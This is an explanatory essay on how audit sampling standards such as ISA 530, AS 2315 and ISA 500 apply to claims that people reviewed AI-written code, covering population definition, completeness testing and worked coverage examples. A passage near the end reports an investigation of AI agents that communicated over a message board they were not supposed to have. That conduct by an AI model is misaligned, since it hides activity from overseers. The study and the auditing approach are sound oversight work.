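# Population definition and sampling units in audit standards, applied to the review of AI output

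## What audit sampling is, and what a claim that AI work was reviewed asserts

Audit sampling means testing only some of the items in a set, with every item having a chance of selection, to draw a conclusion about the whole set. A financial auditor is an accountant, independent of the company, who examines its yearly accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to mislead a reader. Auditors depend on sampling because a large company can record millions of sales, purchases and payments in a year.

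The reasoning holds only if the auditor knows what "the rest" consists of. Auditing standards therefore require the auditor to define the set the conclusion is about and to get evidence that it is complete. The auditor also has to decide what counts as one item and what counts as a failure. Organisations that use AI systems to write software or answer customers face the same problem when they say people review the output. Such a statement is a *review claim*, whether the organisation publishes it or only reports it to its own managers.

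An imaginary company says that people reviewed 95% of its AI-written code changes last quarter. A code change is a set of edits that enters a shared program together. The 95% comes from the company's code system, which lists 40,000 AI-written changes and marks 38,000 of them as reviewed. This ratio, items reviewed divided by all items in the population, is the *review coverage*. An auditor would treat the figure as an untested assertion and would first want to know what kind of assertion it is.

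### Who writes the sampling standards, and whom they bind

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), including ISA 530, which covers sampling. A separate Public Interest Oversight Board supervises its work (IAASB, 2026). The IAASB has no direct power over auditors, so ISA 530 binds them only where a national body adopts it. Several national bodies do so almost word for word.

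The most recent example is *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 530, Audit Sampling* (2026), from New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB). It is secondary legislation that conforms to the IAASB's text, and it applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022), from the Irish regulator IAASA, has the same definitions under the same paragraph numbers. In Australia, the Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB) makes auditing standards that have the force of legislation. An amending instrument from the AUASB (2025) updates the Australian version, ASA 530, along with other standards.

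The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, sets the standards for audits of companies whose shares trade on US markets. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, is older than the board and took effect for audits of periods ending on or after 25 June 1983.

Neither ISA 530 nor AS 2315 requires an auditor to sample. ISA 530 applies once the auditor has decided to sample, and AS 2315 limits the term "audit sampling" to work on the items in an account balance or class of transactions. Neither standard covers a company that publishes a figure about human review of AI work, so they apply to such a company only by analogy. According to the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), the board discussed in June 2026 whether to add assurance over AI and cybersecurity to the technology matters it monitors. Its list of current projects contains no standard on the subject.

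### Why auditors test only some items

The PCAOB justifies sampling by weighing the time and money needed to examine all the data against the risk that examining only part of it will lead to a wrong conclusion and harmful decisions. If that risk is too great to accept any uncertainty, the auditor has to examine everything, but the PCAOB considers this rare.

Sampling also suits large populations because their size has a negligible effect on how many items an auditor needs to test, according to an appendix in the XRB text. An auditor would need to sample roughly as many items from 40,000 code changes as from 400,000. The sample has to be larger when the auditor wants more assurance, expects more failures or will tolerate fewer of them.

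Auditors examine some items individually, such as those so large that a single error could matter on its own, and leave them out of the sample. They may also look at a few transactions just to learn how a business works. The PCAOB does not count this as audit sampling, because the auditor draws no conclusion from it about the transactions as a whole. A manager who reads a handful of AI-written changes to get a feel for them is doing something similar, and learns little about the other 40,000.

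Audit sampling carries two risks. *Sampling risk* is the risk that a sample leads to a different conclusion from the one that testing every item in the same way would give. The auditor may conclude that a procedure works better than it does, which could lead to a wrong audit opinion, or that it works worse, which mostly leads to extra work. *Non-sampling risk* is the risk of a wrong conclusion for any other reason. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who writes to customers to confirm the debts in a company's books. This cannot reveal debts that the company never recorded, however many customers reply.

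The 95% in the example carries no sampling risk, because the company counted every entry on its list. Any problem with the figure is therefore a non-sampling problem. The list may omit changes, or "reviewed" may include a click that took two seconds. A larger count would fix neither problem. The PCAOB similarly notes that auditors can apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a material misstatement.

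### Tests of controls and tests of details

A *control* is a prescribed procedure meant to prevent or catch errors, such as a second person's approval before a payment goes out. In a test of controls, the auditor checks whether people performed the procedure. Here, the auditor selects payments and looks for the approval on each one, and a payment without one is a *deviation*. In a test of details, the auditor checks whether a payment's recorded amount is right, comparing it with the invoice and the bank statement. A wrong amount is a *misstatement*.

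A test of controls yields a rate of deviation, while a test of details yields an estimate in money of the error in the whole account. The auditor compares the deviation rate with the *tolerable rate*, the highest rate at which the auditor would still rely on the control. The PCAOB suggests that a tolerable rate of 5% or less might be reasonable for an auditor who plans to rely heavily on the control and has no other test of it, and 10% or more for one who plans to rely on it less or has other evidence.

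A deviation from a control does not always produce a misstatement. A payment without evidence of approval may still be proper and correctly recorded, so the PCAOB expects misstatements to occur at a lower rate than deviations. People can also carry out a control as prescribed and still miss an error. In an appendix on how auditors quantify risk, the PCAOB describes controls that would prevent or detect serious misstatements "about half the time".

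Auditors test controls mainly to decide how much other work they need to do. If the approvals are reliable, a smaller test of the amounts is enough. Auditors cannot rely on controls alone, because ISA 330, the international standard on how auditors respond to risk, currently requires some direct testing of every material class of transactions, account balance and disclosure, however low the auditor judges the risk to be.

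The IAASB now proposes to drop that blanket requirement, according to a consultation paper from the Australian board, the AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). Under the draft, tests of controls alone could be enough, but only if the underlying risk is below the higher end of the range and not significant, and the controls reduce it to an acceptably low level.

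### What the company in the example has claimed

The imaginary company says that people review its AI's work, which is a claim about a control. To check it, an outsider would select changes from the quarter and look for evidence that a person reviewed each one. The company has not said that the work is correct, which would be a claim about details. To check that, the outsider would look for faults in the code itself, whether or not anybody had reviewed it.

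How many faults a review catches depends on the quality of the reviewing as well as on how much work is reviewed. Readers easily infer from a claim that work was reviewed that its faults were caught, because catching faults is the usual reason for review. Suppose an AI system submitted 40,000 changes, 1,000 of which contained a serious fault, and reviewers saw 95% of them. If the faults were spread evenly, 950 of the faulty changes went to a reviewer. At that coverage, 525 faulty changes get through if reviewers catch half of those they see, and 145 get through if they catch nine in ten.

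A company that offers only a review claim as assurance about its AI's work is therefore relying only on evidence about a control. The ISAs do not currently let an auditor do that for any material part of a set of accounts, and the draft would allow it only where the risk was modest to begin with. Some AI-written code probably meets that condition, such as a change to the colour of a button, but a change to the way a bank checks passwords probably does not.

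One sample can serve both claims. The PCAOB allows a "dual-purpose" sample, in which the auditor uses the same items to test whether a control was applied and whether the recorded amounts are correct. The sample must be large enough for whichever test needs more items, and the auditor evaluates the two results separately. An outsider who tested a sample of the company's changes this way would report both the rate of missing reviews and the rate of faulty changes, since neither rate can be substituted for the other.

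If the company's policy requires review of every AI-written change, a 95% review rate means the control failed on 5% of changes, since the company's own records show no review for 2,000 of them. That already equals the highest rate the PCAOB suggests for an auditor who plans to rely heavily on a control, and nobody has yet checked whether the other 38,000 were reviewed as marked. The comparison is rough, however. The PCAOB cautions that risk levels from sampling in other fields may not suit auditing, because an audit combines many interrelated tests, and an auditor's percentages may likewise not suit software.

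### Where the rules sit

No single standard covers all of audit sampling. ISA 530 defines two of the central terms. In the XRB text, the *population* is the entire set of data from which the auditor selects a sample and about which the auditor wishes to draw conclusions. A *sampling unit* is one of "the individual items constituting a population", such as an invoice, a cheque, a customer's balance or a single unit of money. AS 2315 describes the population in passing, as the items that make up the account balance or class of transactions of interest. It refers to "items" and never uses the term "sampling unit", but an auditor who follows it still has to decide what one item is.

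Neither standard has a separate word for the record from which the auditor picks. Auditors select from a ledger, a log or an export, which may differ from the set they want to know about. We can call that record the *listing*; statisticians call it the sampling frame. A listing has *completeness* if it leaves out no item of the population. The standards on audit evidence, ISA 500 internationally and AS 1105 in the United States, require auditors to obtain evidence of completeness. They also require auditors to test *information produced by the company*, meaning data and reports from the audited organisation's own systems, before relying on it. The code system's list of 40,000 changes is an example of such information.

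| Term | In an audit of payments | In the code example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Every payment in the year | Every AI-written change in the quarter |
| Listing | The payments ledger | The code system's list of 40,000 changes |
| Completeness | The ledger omits no payment | The list omits no AI-written change |
| Sampling unit | One payment, or one dollar | One code change |
| Control | Approval by a second person | Review by a person |
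| Deviation | A selected payment without approval | A selected change without the prescribed review |
| Misstatement | A wrong amount | A faulty change |

### What is in force in December 2026

The core of both sampling standards is stable. An amendment to AS 2315 takes effect on 15 December 2026, but it changes only paragraph .11, which explains non-sampling risk. ISA 530 has also changed little. New Zealand reissued its version after the IAASB revised its standards on fraud and going concern and made amendments about public interest entities, but the definitions match those in the 2022 Irish version. One difference is in the explanatory material, where "the risk of fraud" has become "the risks of material misstatement due to fraud".

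The standards around ISA 530 are changing more than ISA 530 itself. On 5 August 2026 the IAASB published draft revisions of ISA 330, ISA 500 and ISA 520, with comments due by 15 December 2026. ISA 330 and ISA 500 bear directly on review claims, because ISA 330 governs tests of controls and ISA 500 governs the evidence for completeness. ISA 520 covers analytical procedures, such as comparing a recorded figure with the one the auditor would expect.

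ISA 530 is not among the three, and the IAASB lists no project to revise it. The package includes consequential amendments to other standards, and the AUASB's summary names those on audit firms' quality management, the auditor's overall objectives and forming the opinion. The wording of ISA 530 could still change slightly before the texts are final. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final texts for the fourth quarter of 2027. The proposed lead time is about 18 months from approval, so the new rules would first apply to accounting periods beginning around mid-2029.

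## The population: which AI work a claim of review is about

Paragraph 5(b) of IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022) defines a population as the set that the auditor both samples from and draws conclusions about. An auditor who samples from one set and reports on a larger one, which is easy to do, has not met this definition. The auditor can fix this by sampling from the larger set or by limiting the conclusion to the smaller one.

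The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has published guides to sampling since the 1980s. According to the AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (1992), auditors can project sample results only to the population from which they took the sample.

Suppose the imaginary company with the 95% review rate has five software teams, but its code system holds the work of only four. If the company publishes "people reviewed 95% of our AI-written code changes", it is making a claim about all five teams with evidence from only four. A reader could check all 40,000 entries on the list without noticing, because the fifth team's work isn't there.

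### Matching the population to the purpose

Auditors choose a population based on what they want to find out. The PCAOB requires the auditor to determine that the population suits the specific objective of the test, and it warns that testing recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones.

The auditor has to select from another source that would include the missing items. One of the PCAOB's examples concerns unrecorded debts. A company receives goods in December but never records the debt to the supplier, so its year-end accounts show too little debt, even though every debt on its list is genuine. The company will probably pay the supplier in January or February, so the auditor samples payments from those months, identifies those for purchases made before the year end, and checks whether the company had listed the debts.

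The other example concerns unrecorded sales, where goods leave the warehouse with a shipping document but nobody enters a sale. The auditor samples shipping documents and looks for the recorded sale that should match each one.

Both methods work because people create the second source for a different reason than the accounting record. A warehouse needs a shipping document to move goods, whatever the accounts department does afterwards. Either source can still be incomplete, since a company may never pay a debt and goods may leave without paperwork.

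The AICPA applies the same reasoning to a control. An auditor wants to know whether a company's procedure ensures that it bills customers for every shipment. A sample of billed items cannot include an unbilled shipment, so the auditor should usually sample shipped items. This is the closest accounting parallel to a review claim, with AI outputs in place of shipments and reviews in place of bills.

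### Starting from reviews or from outputs

An auditor can draw different conclusions from the same two documents, depending on which one they start with. In an example from UWorld, an exam-preparation company, an auditor who starts from invoices and looks for shipping documents learns whether the recorded sales took place, while one who starts from shipping documents and looks for invoices learns whether the company recorded all its sales. The accountancy body ACCA lists these as separate audit objectives, "occurrence" and "completeness".

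An outsider could likewise test the imaginary company's claim by starting from either the review records or the code changes. Starting from the records, the outsider would pick some of the 38,000, find the code change each one refers to, and look for evidence that a person read that change. This would reveal invented reviews and reviews of changes that do not exist, but it could not reveal changes that reviewers missed, whether there were 2,000 of them or 200,000.

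An outsider can test whether reviewers missed any of the 40,000 changes by selecting a sample of them and looking for a review of each. If the outsider also examines the reviews they find, the same sample shows whether those reviews are real. Outputs are therefore the better starting point for testing a claim about coverage.

A company that takes the numerator and denominator of its review percentage from different systems still needs to test the review records separately. Suppose one system has 38,000 review records and another has 40,000 changes, but 3,000 of the records are second reviews of changes already counted. People reviewed only 35,000 changes, so coverage is 87.5%, not 95%.

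A list of AI work can also depend on the reviews unintentionally. Suppose reviewers label a change "AI-written" while they review it. A change that nobody reviews never gets the label, so it is missing from the list. Measured coverage would be 100% however many changes reviewers skipped, just as a sample of billed items contains no unbilled shipments. Avoiding this requires a list that does not come from the review process, and evidence that the list is complete.

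### Results for part of a population

Auditors often divide a population into groups of similar items, called *strata*, and sample each group separately. Under an appendix to ISA 530, the results from one stratum apply only to the items in it. IAASA's text gives the example of an account in which 20% of the items make up 90% of the value. An auditor may sample only those items and reach a conclusion about that 90%. The auditor needs a further sample or other evidence for the remaining 10%, unless it is too small to matter.

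A single figure for the whole population can hide large differences between strata. Suppose that 8,000 of the company's 40,000 changes affect payments or passwords. If people reviewed 99% of those and 94% of the other 32,000, overall coverage would be 95%. It would also be 95% if they reviewed 79% of the sensitive changes and 99% of the rest. Customers would care a great deal which was true. In accounting, auditors can use an obvious measure to form strata, the money value of each item, but a software company has to decide for itself which changes matter most and explain why.

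Auditors leave the items they examine individually out of the sample, so the PCAOB has them project the errors in the sample only to the remaining items, and then add any errors found in the items they examined individually.

Pooling results from the two groups can give a badly wrong deviation rate. Suppose an outsider checks all 500 changes to the company's password system and finds a proper review of each. The outsider then samples 200 of the other 39,500 changes and finds 12 without a review. That is a deviation rate of 6%, which projects to about 2,370 of those changes. Pooling the results would give 12 failures in 700 checks, or under 2%, because the password changes make up most of the checks but just over 1% of the population.

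High coverage also does not determine what to do about the remainder. AICPA's *Characteristics of Audit Sampling*, a chapter from the 2017 edition of its guide, describes a company that has added $2 million of fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment. Five large items account for $1.6 million and 400 small ones for the other $400,000. An auditor who examines the five has covered 80% of the value, but whether to sample the 400 depends on the risk in the remaining $400,000, not on that percentage. Similarly, the 95% figure does not show whether the 2,000 unreviewed code changes are trivial or dangerous.

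### The period

The PCAOB says that an auditor testing a control should ideally use a selection method that can select items from the whole period under audit. This takes some planning because auditors often begin before the year is over. AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (1983) gives the example of a company that issued 10,000 invoices in ten months. The auditor expects 2,500 more, so he or she selects from the numbers 1 to 12,500 and examines the later invoices once they exist.

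If the company then issues more than 2,500 invoices, the last few have no chance of selection. The guide allows the auditor to redefine the population to exclude them. The auditor can then cover them in another way, for example by taking a separate sample or examining them all.

Companies also change procedures partway through a year. Under the 1992 edition, the auditor chooses between one sample of the whole period and separate samples for the old and new procedures, depending on which procedure the auditor wants to rely on and when. This problem comes up often in AI work, since a company may replace its AI system or relax its review rules at any time. If the imaginary company required review of every change in July and August but only of large changes in September, a quarterly figure would combine two different controls. Someone who wanted to know how the company works now would need the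 September figure.

### The China Green audits

In January 2025 the PCAOB sanctioned a Texas audit firm, SS Accounting and Auditing, and its sole owner, Saima Sayani, over their audits of China Green Agriculture, a US-listed fertiliser producer based in China. According to *PCAOB Fines Texas Firm $65,000 for Auditing Failures* (Bramwell, 2025), the firm had given the company's accounts unqualified opinions, meaning opinions without reservations, in October 2021 and November 2022.

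One of the violations was that the auditors "improperly limited the population" from which they selected sales for testing, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *PCAOB Sanctions Accounting Firm and Partner for Multiple Violations* (2025). As a result, they did no testing on more than 80% of the revenue of one of China Green's larger business segments. The untested revenue was 23% of the company's total sales in the 2021 financial year and 27% in 2022. Even flawless testing of every other sale would have left this revenue unchecked, yet the audit opinions covered the accounts as a whole.

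Besides the narrow population, the PCAOB's announcement (2025) lists insufficient evidence about inventory, inadequate testing of journal entries for fraud and a failure to monitor the firm's own quality control. Without admitting or denying the findings, the firm and Sayani accepted a censure and a joint fine of $65,000. The firm lost its registration and Sayani lost the right to work for a registered firm, though each may apply to return after two years. Because the penalties cover all of these failures, they do not show how seriously the board would take a badly chosen population by itself.

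A second case shows that an auditor can get the population and the sampling wrong separately. In the audit of the 2018 accounts of JMU, another China-based company, the PCAOB found that the auditor had not tested a revenue stream that made up 12% of total revenue. The auditor had also disregarded basic sampling principles for the other 88%, but better sampling there would have provided no evidence about the untested revenue.

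Auditors may narrow a population, and the AICPA notes that it need not be an entire account. The mistake is to then draw a conclusion about everything. A company could do this with AI review by leaving out urgent fixes, which engineers may put into service first and review later, if at all. Suppose a company reports that people reviewed 95% of 40,000 changes, but leaves out another 3,000 urgent fixes, of which people reviewed 600. Including them would lower coverage to just under 90%. An exclusion distorts a claim most when the excluded items are the ones most likely to fail.

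### What a population statement has to fix

ISA 530 does not list what to specify for AI work, but the rules above imply at least six points. An outsider with access to the company's systems should be able to decide from the statement alone whether any given item belongs to the population. The imaginary company might specify these points as follows.

| Point to settle | Too loose to test | Specific enough to apply |
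|---|---|---|
| Systems | "Our AI" | The two coding assistants the company licenses and the one it built |
| What makes an item AI work | "AI-written" | At least one line of the final change came from one of those systems |
| Kinds of output | "Work" | Code changes only; customer emails and data reports are outside |
| Stage | "Produced" | Merged, meaning accepted into the shared program |
| Period | "Recently" | Merged from 1 July to 30 September 2026 |
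| Exclusions | "Except routine changes" | Except 2,100 automatic updates to version numbers |

Naming the systems matters because staff may use tools the company did not supply. If an engineer pastes in code from a personal chatbot account, readers can see that the wording above excludes that code.

The kinds of output matter most when a company makes a general claim, such as "people review our AI's work". Some AI systems now act as agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An agent might send an email or delete a file without producing any code. A review figure for code changes would not cover those actions, just as audit tests of one revenue stream do not cover another.

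The number of items excluded is as important as their description. Readers can compare an exclusion of 2,100 items with a population of 40,000, but they can't tell how large an exclusion is if it is described only as "routine".

The stage at which changes are counted can affect the percentage more than anything else on the list. Suppose the company's AI systems drafted 60,000 changes, of which engineers merged 40,000 and discarded 20,000 unread. By the end of the quarter, the company had deployed 30,000 of the merged changes (put them into the version customers use). People had reviewed about 38,000 of the merged changes, including 29,500 of the deployed ones. The company could accurately report review coverage as 63% of drafts, 95% of merged changes or 98% of deployed changes.

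### Discarded drafts, edited work and other hard cases

Whether the population should include discarded drafts depends on the purpose of the claim. If the company wants to reassure customers about the software they use, the population can consist of merged changes, because an unmerged draft cannot hurt customers. If the company wants to show how often reviewers reject the AI's work, the population has to include drafts. Counting only merged changes would leave out the reviews that did the most good, those in which a reviewer rejected a faulty draft.

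Under ISA 530, an auditor who is testing whether someone authorised each payment and selects a cancelled cheque examines a replacement. IAASA's text allows this only if the auditor is satisfied that the company properly cancelled the cheque. An outsider who selected a discarded draft could similarly replace it after checking that nobody had used it. A draft that an engineer closed and then copied into another change would not qualify for replacement.

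Work that a person has edited is harder to classify. An AI system might write 100 lines, of which an engineer rewrites 60 before merging. This is AI work under the "at least one line" rule, but not under a rule that requires most of the lines to come from an AI system. The narrower rule can lower the coverage figure. Suppose that engineers heavily edited 10,000 of the 40,000 changes and that reviewers saw all 10,000. Excluding them would leave 28,000 reviewed changes out of 30,000, and coverage would fall from 95% to 93%. In other cases the narrower rule would raise coverage, so the company should choose a rule before it counts the changes. It should decide whether the editing itself counts as a review when it defines "reviewed".

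Changes near the end of the period also need a rule. If an AI system drafts a change on 28 September and an engineer merges it on 2 October, the change falls in the next quarter under the wording in the table, which goes by the merge date. Accountants have the same difficulty with sales around the year end, and according to the AICPA, auditors often examine all the significant transactions on either side of that date.

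### Whether AI work has a boundary at all

A critic could object that AI involvement varies by degree, so these definitions draw a line where none exists and any percentage of "AI work reviewed" depends on an arbitrary choice. One programmer accepts an AI system's suggestion for half a line, another asks a chatbot to explain an error and then writes the fix by hand, and a third lets an agent do everything.

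The critic is right that the choice is partly arbitrary, but auditors make such choices too. They may examine every transaction above $25,000, although that threshold is also arbitrary. They can also define a population for an activity that leaves no convenient records. In the AICPA's example, an auditor can check whether bridge toll collectors follow the prescribed procedure by sampling days and locations and observing the collectors at work. A company could review informal chatbot use similarly, by choosing teams and days at random and observing how people check the chatbots' output. A boundary chosen for convenience does little harm if the company states it in advance and keeps it the same from one period to the next.

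The objection is stronger when it concerns who defines the population. China Green had reported its total sales, so the PCAOB could express the untested revenue as 23% and 27% of a known figure. A company that reports on AI review usually chooses its own total, and outsiders may have nothing to compare it with. The company can reduce this problem by also publishing its coverage under a second reasonable definition. The choice of definition hardly matters if coverage is 95% under one and 93% under the other, but readers need to see both figures if coverage is 95% for merged changes and 63% for drafts.

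A company could instead report on all code changes, whether or not AI wrote them. Suppose AI systems wrote about 90% of all changes, and people reviewed 95%. Even if every unreviewed change was AI-written, people must have reviewed at least 94% of the AI-written ones. The estimate of the AI share can be rough, since the minimum is still about 94% if the true share is 80%. But if AI systems wrote only 10% of the changes, people might have reviewed only half of the AI-written ones. This approach therefore works best for companies where AI contributes to nearly everything, which would also find it hardest to separate AI-written changes from the rest.

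## Completeness: showing that the list of AI work leaves nothing out

The imaginary company's listing leaves out one of its five software teams. Suppose that team merged another 10,000 AI-written changes, so the true population is 50,000. Coverage could then be anywhere from 76% (38,000 of 50,000), if nobody reviewed the missing changes, to 96% (48,000 of 50,000), if people reviewed all of them.

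The published 95% is near the top of that range because the company has marked nearly everything on its list as reviewed. The missing changes could raise the figure by at most one point but could lower it by as much as 19. They probably lower it, since work that bypasses the main code system may well bypass its built-in review step too. The range widens quickly as the number of missing changes grows.

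| Changes missing from the listing | Coverage if nobody reviewed them | Coverage if people reviewed all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 93.8% | 95.1% |
| 2,000 | 90.5% | 95.2% |
| 5,000 | 84.4% | 95.6% |
| 10,000 | 76.0% | 96.0% |

To narrow the range, the company needs evidence about what is missing. To claim coverage of at least 90% whatever happened to the missing changes, it has to show that the list omits no more than about 2,200 of them, because 38,000 is 90% of 42,222. This is easier than proving that the list omits nothing.

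### What the standards require

In IAASA's text of ISA 530, paragraph A5 of the explanatory material states that an auditor who samples performs procedures to obtain evidence that the population is complete. The paragraph describes this as part of fulfilling paragraph 10 of ISA 500, which requires the auditor to select items in a way that serves the purpose of the test.

Paragraph 9 of XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026) also requires the auditor to evaluate whether information produced by the company is reliable enough for the audit. Where necessary, this includes obtaining evidence that the information is accurate and complete. For example, the explanatory material notes that when an auditor tests payments for authorisation, the results are less reliable if the list of payments is incomplete.

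According to the XRB, enquiry alone does not ordinarily provide enough evidence that a control worked or that there is no material misstatement. So an engineer's assurance that an export "contains everything" would need support from another source.

The American rule, paragraph .10 of AS 1105, is worded more firmly, without the qualifier "where necessary". The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) explains that the auditor should either test the accuracy and completeness of the company's information or test the controls over it. The auditor should also evaluate whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the purpose.

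Companies also give auditors information that they received from others, such as bank records and customers' orders. The PCAOB acknowledged in *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) that its standards did not specify what auditors should do with such information in electronic form. A new paragraph, .10A, sets requirements for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, and then test either whether the company modified it or the controls over its handling.

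The Center for Audit Quality (2025), which represents the auditors of US public companies, asked for a one-year delay to paragraph .10A of AS 1105 because the requirement was unclear and might impose large costs for little benefit. The PCAOB kept the date but softened the rule. Under its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), an auditor may skip the separate test after concluding that there is at most a remote possibility that the information was modified in a way that makes it unreliable.

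The August 2026 draft of ISA 500 keeps the accuracy and completeness test for company information. According to the AUASB, a new paragraph 13 would also require the auditor to obtain evidence that the information is reliable, either by testing the relevant controls or by other procedures. The draft lists five attributes of reliable information: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would judge which of these matter in a given case. The draft is still open for comment, so the wording may change.

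The draft also treats outside information as the company's own once the company has processed it into its systems. For example, if a company downloads usage data from the firm that supplies its AI models and loads it into an internal dashboard, an auditor following the draft would consider the accuracy and completeness of the dashboard's figures.

### How often auditors fall short

PCAOB inspectors examine a selection of audits each year and send the audit firm a "comment form" when they observe a deficiency. PCAOB staff reported that about 17% of these forms in each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles described insufficient testing of the accuracy and completeness of company information or other data and reports. The percentage is a share of comment forms, not of audits.

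The 17% includes several kinds of failure. In some cases, the auditor did not sufficiently test whether the list used to select items for a test of details was complete, even for an account with a significant risk. The staff give the example of a list of new fixed assets. An auditor who does not test whether that list is complete may be unable to detect errors or fictitious additions.

More recent figures count deficiencies of every kind, so they cannot show whether auditors have become better at testing lists. In the 2025 inspections, six of the 64 PricewaterhouseCoopers audits that the PCAOB reviewed had deficiencies serious enough for the main section of the inspection report, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. The four largest firms improved together from 2024 to 2025, and the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’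 PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the probability that chance explains this at 1 in 14,000. The cause could be better auditing or a change in how the PCAOB inspects.

*Report IFIAR «2025 Annual Survey of Inspection Findings»* (2026), from the Swiss audit regulator FAOA, summarises a survey of inspections of the six largest global audit networks. Inspectors had at least one finding in 35% of the listed-company audits they examined in 2025, compared with 34% in 2024.

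A deficiency of this kind rarely means that the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* notes that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement, where the company had to correct its published accounts. Likewise, an untested list of AI work may be complete, but the company has no good reason to be confident that it is. Auditors are legally required to test their lists, and inspectors check whether they did. Companies that publish figures on AI review usually have no such requirement or inspectors, so they probably skip the test more often.

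### Comparing the listing with an independent total

An auditor who receives a list of payments can add it up and compare the total with the general ledger, the company's central accounting record. If the list adds up to $9.2 million and the ledger shows $9.6 million, the auditor has to explain the $400,000 difference.

For AI work, the nearest independent total is often the model provider's bill. Many companies pay an outside provider for access to AI models, commonly by the amount of text the models process. The provider therefore has a financial reason to count all of that text, whether or not the resulting work reaches the customer's list.

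Suppose the imaginary company's bill for the quarter is $500,000, broken down by the access keys it gave to each team. The four teams in the listing account for $400,000, and a fifth key accounts for the other $100,000, so the outsider knows that a team is missing. The four teams spent an average of $10 per merged change, so the fifth may have merged about 10,000. This estimate is rough, since some teams spend more than others on questions and discarded drafts. But it is far above 2,200, the number of missing changes at which the company could no longer be sure of 90% coverage, so the outsider would investigate.

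A provider's bill leaves out models that the company runs on its own computers and chatbot accounts that employees pay for themselves. A bill for a flat monthly subscription does not show how much work the model did.

The outsider also has to make sure that nobody altered the billing data after it left the provider. The PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* (2025) describes a similar problem with bank data. A company receives details of customers' payments through an automatic feed from its bank and converts them into a format its own system can store. The auditor can compare a selection of these payments with bank statements already shown to be reliable, or test the controls over the feed. An outsider could similarly compare the company's usage dashboard with the provider's invoices. Getting the invoices directly from the provider would be better, because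 the PCAOB treats evidence that the auditor obtains directly as more reliable.

Totals can match even when the listing contains errors that cancel out. If the listing contains 3,000 duplicates and omits 3,000 real changes, it still has the right number of entries. The outsider should therefore remove duplicates before comparing totals.

### Looking for gaps in a number series

Companies usually number their invoices and cheques in order. If a list contains invoices 4,017 and 4,019 but not 4,018, the auditor asks for the missing invoice or for evidence that the company cancelled it.

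Many code systems number proposed changes in sequence. Suppose the quarter's 70,000 numbers run from 110,001 to 180,000, and the listing includes 40,000 of them. The other 30,000 should be changes that people wrote, drafts that nobody merged, or bug reports, in systems that number them in the same series. The outsider opens a sample of the 30,000. Any merged, AI-written change in the sample is an omission from the listing.

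This test can find changes that are missing because nobody labelled them "AI-written", which a comparison of totals might not reveal, but it misses changes that never received a number in that series. The fifth team's 10,000 changes are numbered separately in a different system, so they leave no gap in this one. Some code systems also let senior engineers alter the shared program directly, without a numbered change. The outsider therefore needs a list of all the company's code systems and projects, and should check who has permission to make these direct changes.

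### Tracing items from another source

Deployment records can reveal code changes missing from the list, just as shipping documents reveal unrecorded sales. The tool that deploys a new version of a company's software usually records which changes went into that version.

Suppose the outsider picks 200 deployed changes from across the company and establishes that AI systems wrote 120 of them. If 24 of the 120 are not in the listing, the listing is missing about 20% of AI-written changes. The true population would then be around 50,000, subject to chance variation in the sample and assuming that undeployed changes are missing at the same rate.

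Establishing which changes AI systems wrote is the hard part, because the outsider cannot rely on the label being tested. Some companies route their employees' requests to AI models through a central server called a gateway, which can log each request and response. The outsider can search those logs for the text of a change, or take a sample of logged responses that contain code and look for the changes in which engineers used it. Neither search can find work from tools that do not pass through the gateway.

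The test can also become impossible if it is done too late. The XRB warns that some electronic information may be impossible to retrieve after a certain period, so an auditor may have to ask the company to keep it. If a gateway deletes its logs after 30 days, an outsider who arrives in October cannot trace anything from July.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) applied this kind of test to the records of AI agents. Their investigation for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, covered a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating communicated with one another over a message board they were not supposed to have. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of a single agent.

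To find out how complete the transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but many of the transcripts had gaps, so the set captured only a bit over 90% of it. A company could similarly have a record of nearly every agent run that lacks some of what the agents did, and a person who reviewed the whole record would not see the missing actions.

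### Inspecting the query

A listing usually comes from a query, an instruction that specifies which records a database should return. Every condition in a query can exclude records that belong in the population. The PCAOB's staff remind auditors to identify both the sources of the data in a report and how the company generates the report.

| Feature of the query | How it can lose AI-written changes | A check |
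|---|---|---|
| It names each project to include | Someone starts a new project and does not add it | Compare the names with a full list of projects |
| It selects changes labelled "AI-written" | An engineer or tool does not apply the label | Examine a sample of unlabelled changes |
| It covers 1 July to 30 September | A time-zone setting moves some of the last day's changes into October | Run it again with an extra day at each end |
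| It has a maximum number of rows | The export stops at the limit without a warning | Count the matching records in the database itself |
| It runs under one employee's account | That employee cannot open restricted projects | Run it again from an account with full access |

A listing with exactly 40,000 entries should be enough to make an outsider suspect a row limit. The outsider should run the query or watch someone run it, because a written description may not match the query that produced the file.

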